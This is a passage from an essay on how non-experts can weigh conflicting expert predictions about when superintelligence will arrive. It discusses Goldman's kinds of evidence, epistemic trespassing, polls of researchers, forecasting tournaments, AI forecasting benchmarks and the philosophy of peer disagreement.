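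Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for skill that covers some of a professional's tasks but not others. An auditor, for example, may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Neither the professional nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends, because a baseless hunch can feel as certain as a sound one. An AI researcher's confidence is therefore good evidence about the cause of a bug but not about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

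This applies to intuition, but if a researcher supports a date with an explicit calculation, other people can check the calculation. Researchers also face questions between debugging and superintelligence, such as which tests next year's models will pass. They learn the answers within months, so those who keep making such predictions have a chance to become good at them.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

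Someone who cannot evaluate the question directly can still try to work out which experts to trust. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use when two experts disagree: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their credentials and reputation, their interests and biases, and their track records.

**Arguments.** A novice can assess some parts of an expert's argument but not others. People with no training in AI can follow LeCun's comparison of text with sight, or the objection about people born blind. It is much harder for them to judge whether a shortage of chips would stall automated research. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something in such cases by watching the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more, though a quick and polished manner may only show practice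 at debating. Neither side has won the present dispute in this way. For example, proponents have good replies to Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, but they have not shown that a speed-up in AI research will sustain itself.

**Numbers.** Agreement among experts counts only so far as they reached their views independently. Suppose an expert, X, believes some claim. This should multiply a novice's odds on the claim by

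P(X believes it, if it is true) / P(X believes it, if it is false).

If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice should multiply the odds again, this time by

P(Y agrees with X, if it is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if it is false).

If X is twice as likely to believe the claim when it is true as when it is false, a novice who began at even odds moves to 2 to 1 on learning that X believes it. If Y also believes it, and is equally reliable and worked independently, the odds rise to 4 to 1. If Y would have followed X either way, Y's agreement adds no evidence and the odds stay at 2 to 1, however many followers X has. The same is true if Y is not a disciple but is as likely to agree with X's mistakes as with X's correct beliefs.

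The opinions of a thousand employees who look at the same internal charts and discuss them with one another count for much less than a thousand independent opinions. The same is true of a thousand academics whose teachers all taught them to distrust grand claims about AI. People in both groups still add something if they examine the evidence critically and would sometimes catch an error. But a novice can rarely tell how much they add, which also makes the large surveys of researchers harder to interpret.

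A doctorate or a prize shows that established experts respect a person's command of the field. Such credentials can distinguish AI researchers from people who have only read about AI. But universities don't test students on when superintelligence will arrive, and the usual prizes reward inventions and discoveries, so credentials help little in deciding which of two eminent researchers to believe.

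**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Staff at AI companies similarly have a financial interest in the technology. Goldman is more worried about a bias shared by a whole field, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias. Researchers in a field might exaggerate their results to attract funding, or never hear from people with a different view.

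Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can see who was right. Similarly, people who could not have predicted when AI would prove a famous conjecture can now check who did. Novices can only check predictions about events that have already happened, so track records test forecasts of superintelligence indirectly.

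*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing the experts will not reliably lead a novice to a better-justified opinion. In this dispute, that is largely true of comparing credentials or the number of experts on each side, since both sides have eminent supporters and nobody knows how independent they are. Assessing arguments and track records is more helpful, because a patient outsider can partly check them.

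### Whose field the question belongs to

Winikoff's comparison with bridges assumes that AI researchers are the right experts on the future of AI, as engineers are on bridges. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives reasons to doubt this. An epistemic trespasser is an expert in one field who judges questions in another without the evidence or skills to do it well. The chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, became one when he claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. On Winikoff's view, a physicist who makes claims about superintelligence seems to be doing much the same.

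However, Ballantyne calls some questions "hybridized" because they need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires geology and climate science as well as the study of fossils. An expert who answers such a question using only one field's evidence or skills is trespassing on the others.

Predicting when superintelligence will arrive requires expertise from several fields. AI researchers know best what present methods can do and where they fail. But the date also depends on whether investors will keep paying for more chips, which is a question for economists, and on how long rapid technological trends usually last, which historians of technology study. Turning all this into a probability is a separate skill. Researchers who name a date based only on their knowledge of the models are therefore going beyond their expertise, as are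 economists who rule out an early date only because electricity spread slowly.

Even a narrow, seemingly technical question can draw on expertise from outside AI research. For example, Cotra estimated how much AI speeds up AI research with a formula that combines labour and computing power in the way economists combine labour and machinery.

Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer:

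- **The other field has nothing relevant to add.** This is sometimes true, and nobody needs to consult astrologers. But a person usually has to know a field fairly well to dismiss it, and an engineer who has never read any economics is not in a position to say that economists have nothing to contribute.
- **One's own evidence settles the question.** If it did, informed people would probably have stopped arguing.
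- **One's skills carry over to the other field.** In a classic experiment, boys shot at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. Skills do transfer, then, but Ballantyne describes research showing that transfer between different fields often fails and that people may not notice when it has. Someone with the right skills may also still lack the other field's evidence.

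Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, advise experts who venture outside their field either to learn the other field or to avoid confident answers. Such experts can also give a conditional answer. An AI researcher can reasonably say that present methods would reach some level of ability if computing power kept growing at its present rate, and leave the question of whether it will to people who study chips and investment.

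The economist Noah Smith objects, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, that somebody has to decide who counts as a trespasser. Ballantyne's examples include the biologist Richard Dawkins, but writing about religion has been a major part of Dawkins's work. Bostrom is similarly hard to classify because he has long studied superintelligence. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also know how and to whom to defer.

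AI researchers are the right experts on what AI systems can do now and what might be wrong with a claimed result. They are only one of several groups with expertise relevant to predicting when smarter-than-human AI might arrive. The most credible forecasters have learned enough from the other fields to recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

### Polls and lists of luminaries

Arguments about what "the experts" think have often relied on a poll or a list of names. In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special report on the singularity. According to *Science Fiction Biology* (2008), the magazine asked scientists and technologists whether the singularity or machine consciousness would occur. One was Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip-maker Intel, known for predicting the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. Stanford's *The Naïveté of "Exponential"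 Growth* (2010) reports that he answered that a singularity was unlikely ever to occur.

Moore knew as much as anyone about chips, but chips are only part of the question. The word "singularity" also combined several predictions. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), the singularity begins with the first computer of greater-than-human intelligence, which sets off new generations of machines within weeks or days and then explosive economic growth. A person who expected the first computer but not the rapid changes after it could truthfully answer no. IEEE Spectrum's editorial *Waiting for the Rapture* went further and described believers as people who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds. The poll is therefore weak evidence that its respondents doubted smarter-than-human machines.

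In 2017 the magazine asked a new group the narrower question of when computers would be as capable as the human brain. One respondent expected this by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017). The group included the chief architect of IBM's Watson system and the founder of a transhumanist movement, so a different choice of respondents could easily have produced a different range of answers.

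In 2015, between these two polls, several articles contrasted worried celebrities such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking with real AI researchers, who supposedly knew better. They quoted LeCun and Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu. The blogger Scott Alexander responded with a list of AI researchers in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. The list mixes beliefs about timing with beliefs about danger, because living researchers qualified if they were prominent in AI and had made several strong statements that a singularity was near, that superintelligence was extremely dangerous, or both.

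Alexander's list included Stuart Russell, a co-author of the field's standard textbook; Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. This refuted the claim that no serious AI researcher held such views. It could not show how common those views were, because Alexander chose people for their opinions, but the articles he was answering had the same defect. He also thought the two sides disagreed less than their lists implied. He agreed with the sceptics' repeated points that AI was nowhere near the human level and that nobody should ban AI research.

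The dates on Alexander's list varied widely. Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. Legg had said that AI would pass the human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". That caveat describes the present argument over AGI fairly well, but it also makes his predicted date hard to evaluate.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni tried to replace such lists with a count by asking fellows of the AAAI, researchers whom the society has honoured for their work, when they thought superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would arrive. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* reports that 92 per cent thought it was beyond the foreseeable horizon, including about 25 per cent who answered "never". The other 67 per cent or so chose "more than 25 years", the latest date available. One commented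 that it would probably take centuries, but anyone who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have had to choose the same answer.

Etzioni presented the result as evidence that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, that a question about dates could not show this. The poll is more useful as evidence about timing, where it is compatible with the survey by Müller and Bostrom, which Alexander had cited for the other side. The most cited authors in that survey typically did not expect even HLMI until around 2050, so most of them would presumably have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence as well. Etzioni's poll adds the finding that about a quarter of a distinguished group expected superintelligence never to arrive.

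### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that superintelligence could be disastrous, and Hinton has put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 per cent. LeCun dismisses such fears. The three disagree mainly about danger, though people often cite them as split over whether superintelligence is coming. All three think that machines can surpass people, though LeCun doubts that language models will do so.

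The prize doesn't help a novice choose among the three, because all of them have it, and a two-to-one majority means little in a group of three close colleagues. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction, argues that the disagreement is itself a sign that the field is immature, because experts in a mature technical field do not disagree so deeply about how a machine will behave. Almost every scientist in the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic, while the most decorated AI researchers cannot agree about the danger of what they are building.

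The disagreement is some evidence that the science is immature, although people can also disagree about danger because they expect different things of governments and companies. If the science is immature, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all have less authority. Researchers who lack a settled theory of why their systems improve also have less reason to be confident that smarter-than-human AI will arrive early or that it will arrive late. The website's own advice is to judge the arguments rather than count the experts.

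### Company and university researchers

Where researchers work also seems to affect what they expect. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that does AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding assistants to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

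Some researchers did not fit this division. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change rather than a sudden take-off. A PhD student doubted that current language models could have groundbreaking ideas, but expected AI to find significantly more efficient pretraining methods within a year or two.

The interviewees explained the gap in several ways. A former company researcher said insiders had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Others said company leaders encouraged discussion of self-improvement, while an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem uninformed. People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies, and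 sceptics noted that companies have investors to impress.

Outsiders have a reason to defer to company researchers if those researchers are more confident because they have seen better evidence, but if they are more confident because believers took the jobs, their agreement adds little evidence, as with Y's agreement in Goldman's calculation. Academic doubt also deserves less weight if it comes partly from fear of ridicule.

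The interviews cannot settle which explanation matters most. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through publications on subjects such as self-improving AI, and ten through personal recommendations and a training programme in AI safety, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. One researcher identified the themes alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to help classify the answers.

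Former employees can help separate the explanations, because they have seen the internal evidence but no longer work among believers. The four in this study had mixed views on how clear the path was, which slightly supports the idea that company culture matters. But METR's assessment of Anthropic changed Lifland and colleagues' dates, which suggests that company researchers did know something outsiders did not, although forecasters whose dates were already early may have been easier to persuade than a typical professor.

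## Whether forecasting records show whom to believe

AI researchers seldom find out whether their long-range predictions were right, so outsiders might prefer to listen to people whose past forecasts have been scored. The argument for doing so rests mostly on studies of political forecasting. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. A tournament run by a US intelligence research agency later showed that some people do much better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues called the most accurate two per cent of its participants superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those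 of ordinary participants. Lower scores are better, and the superforecasters' score was a quarter lower.

Their methods need no inside knowledge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide. He checked exactly what the question would count, noted that the share was 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024, and estimated that it would double every year:

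0.27 × 2³ ≈ 2.2 per cent in 2027

2.2 × 2³ ≈ 17 per cent in 2030.

Mayland also imagined that his forecast had failed and asked what would have caused it. The experts who made forecasts on the same question gave a median of 7.3 per cent for 2027, and he suspects that they paid too little attention to regulation and other physical-world obstacles. Once the 2027 result is known, anyone will be able to check whose forecast was closer.

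*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out that tournament organisers write questions with clear terms and definite answers, which most real situations lack. The arrival of superintelligence is much less clearly defined. Superforecasters may also lose their advantage when the subject is AI, even on clearly defined questions.

### The tournament of 2022

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over the next few months they answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The tournament was mainly about dangers to humanity, but many questions were about ordinary measures of progress, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025.

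Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each had assigned to four outcomes, all of which occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
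| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Brier scores for that question are

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

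domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835.

The experts scored better, but both scores were far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 per cent would have received.

Suppose an onlooker thought beforehand that the two groups were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress. On the same figures, the gold medal was about 3.7 times (8.6 ÷ 2.3) as probable under the experts' picture as under the superforecasters'. The onlooker's even odds should therefore shift to 3.7 to 1, or a 79 per cent chance that the experts had the better picture.

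That calculation assumes that one of the two groups was right. A third person who had given the medal a 50 per cent chance would gain on the experts by a factor of 5.8, so the result favours the experts only over the superforecasters. The medal also shifted the odds far more than its absence would have. If AI had failed to win gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have gained by a factor of only 97.7 ÷ 91.4, or 1.07, and even odds would have moved to just 52 per cent. It would take about twenty independent failures of this kind to cancel one gold medal. Forecasters who give low probabilities to dramatic progress can therefore look good for years on very little evidence, then lose most of their credit after a single event.

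### Four surprises with one cause

The experts gave all four AI outcomes a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. The outcomes are closely related, so one cannot multiply these factors as if they were independent, which would give odds of about 65 to 1, or a 98 per cent chance, that the experts had the more accurate view. Large language models produced all four outcomes, and improvements that help a model with competition mathematics tend to help it with exam questions too. A person who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have missed all four for that reason alone.

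In the extreme case, the four outcomes are all one event, "language models improve much faster than expected". Taking each group's average probability as its forecast of that event gives a ratio of 24.6 ÷ 9.7, or about 2.5, which moves even odds only to 72 per cent. The right figure is presumably between 72 and 98 per cent, and probably nearer 72 because the tests have so much in common. The Forecasting Research Institute also singled out these outcomes as surprises, so they are a poor sample of everything the two groups predicted.

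The experts' better results on AI may owe something to general optimism as well as to knowledge. Experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who knew nothing about either field but expected all technology to advance quickly would have beaten the superforecasters on AI and lost to them on climate.

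An earlier contest gives clearer evidence that knowledge of the field helps forecasters. From 2021 to 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI scores on tests including MATH, and Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters were still predicting scores that were too low. The researchers had practice with prompt feedback, which Kahneman and Klein say intuition needs, and apparently learned from it.

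### Accuracy over all 38 questions

Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate on the tournament questions that had resolved. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have fallen at about the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

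Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large improvement, but the medians still outperformed the no-change formula only weakly and did not outperform the trend formula. An outsider who simply extended current trends would have done as well as a group of superforecasters.

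The formulas did well in large part because of the questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and for those it is hard to beat the assumption that things will go on as before. In the dispute over machine intelligence, both sides predict that a current trend will change. Proponents expect AI research to speed itself up, and sceptics of the method expect progress in language models to run out. A high score on 38 questions where trends mostly continued is therefore weak evidence that a person can tell when a trend will change.

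The institute found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the long run. The correlations with participants' estimates of various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, and the best short-run forecasters did not share one view of the future. These estimates are about danger, so the result does not directly concern when smarter-than-human machines will arrive. Luck also strongly affects anyone's score over 38 questions and would hide any weak relation.

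### What forecasters expected of 2025

A later survey tested the link with timing itself. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter on AI, asked people to predict how AI would progress by the end of the year, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 replies. Half the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so they were largely proponents. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

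| Measure | Starting level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
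| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, but clearly too low for Cybench and, to a lesser extent, for OSWorld. The almost perfect median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between two opposite errors. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10 per cent above it among those who answered afterwards.

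The revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could give a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges contained it, which is respectable calibration, but on revenue only 58 per cent did.

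Some of the people who helped design the survey saw a hint about timing in these results. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that respondents gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmarks, which "would naively indicate" that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those with earlier dates. Their average score was slightly better (0.059 against −0.014, where higher is better), but the gap could easily be due to chance.

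Epoch AI's explanation is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Someone may predict rapid gains on every benchmark and still expect HLMI to take decades, because they think benchmarks leave out most of what a job involves. RE-Bench uses self-contained problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. If two people forecast the same scores but different dates for HLMI, a year of correct benchmark forecasts cannot show which date is right. The revenue result may be more informative, since customers pay for usefulness rather than test scores. Even this unusually optimistic group underestimated revenue by nearly half.

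### LEAP's forecasts begin to resolve

Events have already overtaken several of the LEAP panel's predictions. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI accuracy on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was nearly five years early, but one reader pointed out that it meant solving 5 problems out of 15. Four earlier models had solved one each, making three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number AI had solved.

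The panel's forecasts for METR's 80 per cent time horizon fared similarly. The record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.5 hours, close to the experts', and the public's was 3 hours. The Mythos preview's result, published before the survey closed, was just over 3 hours, which passed the public's median and nearly reached the other two. The final figure depends on the best model of 2026. Naam's indirect estimate for September would make all three medians far too low, but it was based on other benchmarks rather than METR's own tasks.

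The forecast about mathematics is the hardest to score. In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, and superforecasters gave much the same answers. For 2030, a quarter of the experts said 50 per cent or more, and another quarter said 10 per cent or less. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result about a year after the survey, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

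Yet nobody has won or lost on this question, because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The one earlier prize took more than seven years. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of its challenges. A computer has checked Anthropic's proof of the hypothesis, but that does not satisfy the prize rules by itself because mathematicians must also understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026). This may take a while, as Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem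 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026).

The rules make a "yes" by the end of 2027 impossible for either proof, so everyone who gave that date a low probability will score well, including people who were sure that AI could do nothing of the kind. Mayland read the rules in 2025, worked out that a qualifying solution would have to appear before the end of that year, and put the chance at 2 per cent. He was pleased to find the detail because it would improve his Brier score. The experts' 10 per cent suggests that many of them missed it or didn't take it seriously. Reading the rules closely is a real forecasting skill, and a superforecaster's record partly measures it, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do.

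The panelists' written reasons are more revealing than their probabilities. Some with low forecasts pointed to the two-year wait, and they were right. Others argued that language models could not make deep conceptual breakthroughs, or that AI would first need an entirely new architecture. One expert thought current AI was incapable of such creative mathematics and that any new results it did get would be easy for a leading mathematician. The proofs count heavily against these arguments, whatever the prize committee eventually decides. Many panelists with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company, with a team of mathematicians, was within a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Another company announced a solution to Navier–Stokes about two months after that period ended. Two people can therefore receive the same score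 for opposite reasons, with only one having learned something that will help with the next forecast.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems caught up with both superforecasters and experts while researchers were comparing the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on real-world questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had 0.101. At about that time, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that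 it could no longer distinguish the accuracy of the best systems from that of superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models.

This too came sooner than the forecasters had expected. In a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI drew level about two years before the earliest of these dates, although drawing level is a lower bar than beating the benchmark.

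Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives several reasons to discount such a result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake, but its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and AI systems now answer different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement does. New systems also enter every two weeks, so one will eventually come out ahead by luck.

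Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a further problem with the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets, where forecasters see the current market price before they answer. By August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough results to judge, 442 had done worse than the price they were shown, and none had reliably done better. If all 527 had only matched the price, about 26 would have appeared to beat it by chance at the usual one-in-twenty standard, so Dominus requires stronger evidence from any single entrant. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. A tie between them on these questions could therefore mean that both did little more than repeat it.

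Live contests avoid some of these difficulties, because people and machines answer the same questions at the same time. The best known is the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election. In the last cup completed before July 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, AI systems took the top two places for the first time, according to AFP's October article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Luck can strongly affect results over fifty questions, so a win does not prove that the winner is the best forecaster. But in a separate Metaculus comparison, ten professionals and ten of the best AI systems finished in a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The best machines and the best people now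 seem about equally good at questions of this sort.

If an outstanding forecasting record is what makes someone a "top thinker", some of the top thinkers are now computer programs. One could reasonably object that a program can predict elections well without having thought deeply about anything, but that objection applies to human forecasters too. A record shows that a forecaster's probabilities were accurate, but it doesn't show how much the forecaster understands. Asking the winning programs when superintelligence will arrive wouldn't settle the dispute either. They earned their records on the same short-run questions as the superforecasters, so it is just as unclear whether their skill extends that far.

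The result is also evidence about whether smarter-than-human machine intelligence is likely. Forecasting world events is broad intellectual work in which no proof checker can verify a draft, and until recently the best people were clearly better at it than any machine. The result therefore weakens the objection that AI excels only in mathematics and software, but doesn't fully answer it, because events such as elections eventually provide clear answers to train and test against.

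### From next year to the unprecedented

Some of what makes a good forecaster should carry over to any question. People who know how often they are wrong will not announce that superintelligence is certain by 2028 or impossible before 2100. They will ask what the word means and change their estimate when the evidence changes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives a reason for optimism about forecasting AI in particular. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular, as it was on several measures of AI. If that regularity lasts, people who read trends well in 2026 will still have a useful skill in 2036.

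A good forecasting record may mislead if past trends do not continue. A forecaster who assumes they will continue will be right in most years and build an excellent record, then be badly wrong in the year when things change. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposes new kinds of forecasting tournament, acknowledges that long-term debates stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims. In a study of 22 people, the institute has since looked for short-run questions that would change people's minds about the long run, but the study was about the danger from AI rather than when advanced AI might arrive.

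One question in the 2022 tournament, whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, comes close to the real dispute. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). That would leave an onlooker about as unsure whom to trust as before, and would do little to discredit a proponent who had given AGI a 9 per cent chance by 2030.

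Meanwhile, the two groups have moved closer together. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median dates for AGI and for models that can do eight-hour software tasks were two or three years earlier than the experts'. Someone who followed the experts because of the Olympiad forecasts would now hold slightly later dates than someone who trusted the superforecasters. Evidence about which group underestimated AI progress in 2022 may not apply to what experts and superforecasters believe today.

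Forecasters of almost every kind have underestimated AI's test scores more often than overestimated them, and they did so again in the LEAP surveys after several years of warnings. So anyone predicting next year's scores should probably guess higher than feels natural. The AI Digest survey gives some reason to doubt that the same correction justifies an earlier date for superintelligence, because people who gave later dates predicted the scores just as well.

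Sarma and colleagues recommend more tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, together with research into which short-run measures predict later ones. The research is more important, because without it more correct forecasts would only show more precisely who is good at predicting the near future. The next large batch of questions from 2022 resolves in 2030 and will show whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight, though most experts expect AGI to be much more than eight years away.

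## How much disagreement should lower confidence

Neither a person's standing in AI research nor their forecasting record clearly shows whether to trust their predicted date for smarter-than-human machines. Anyone with an opinion therefore has to decide how to respond to informed people who disagree. Philosophers have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two people learn that they disagree on a question despite being *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are about equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about it.

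### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the best-known example. Five friends at dinner agree to add a 20 per cent tip and split the bill equally. One works out in his head that each owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less sure of $43 and consider $45 about as likely.

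This is the equal-weight view, which the philosopher Adam Elga also defends. If one peer gives a claim a 70 per cent chance and the other gives it 30, both should move to 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) explains that the friends average their confidence in each answer, not the answers themselves, so neither has reason to believe that the share is $44. Likewise, someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 and meets a peer who expects it in 2060 should take both dates seriously rather than settle on 2045.

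The main argument for the view is that the two peers are in the same position. If two equally reliable thermometers give different readings, holding one of them is no reason to trust it over the other. Elga adds that people who always favoured their own judgement when they disagreed with a peer would eventually conclude that they were the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

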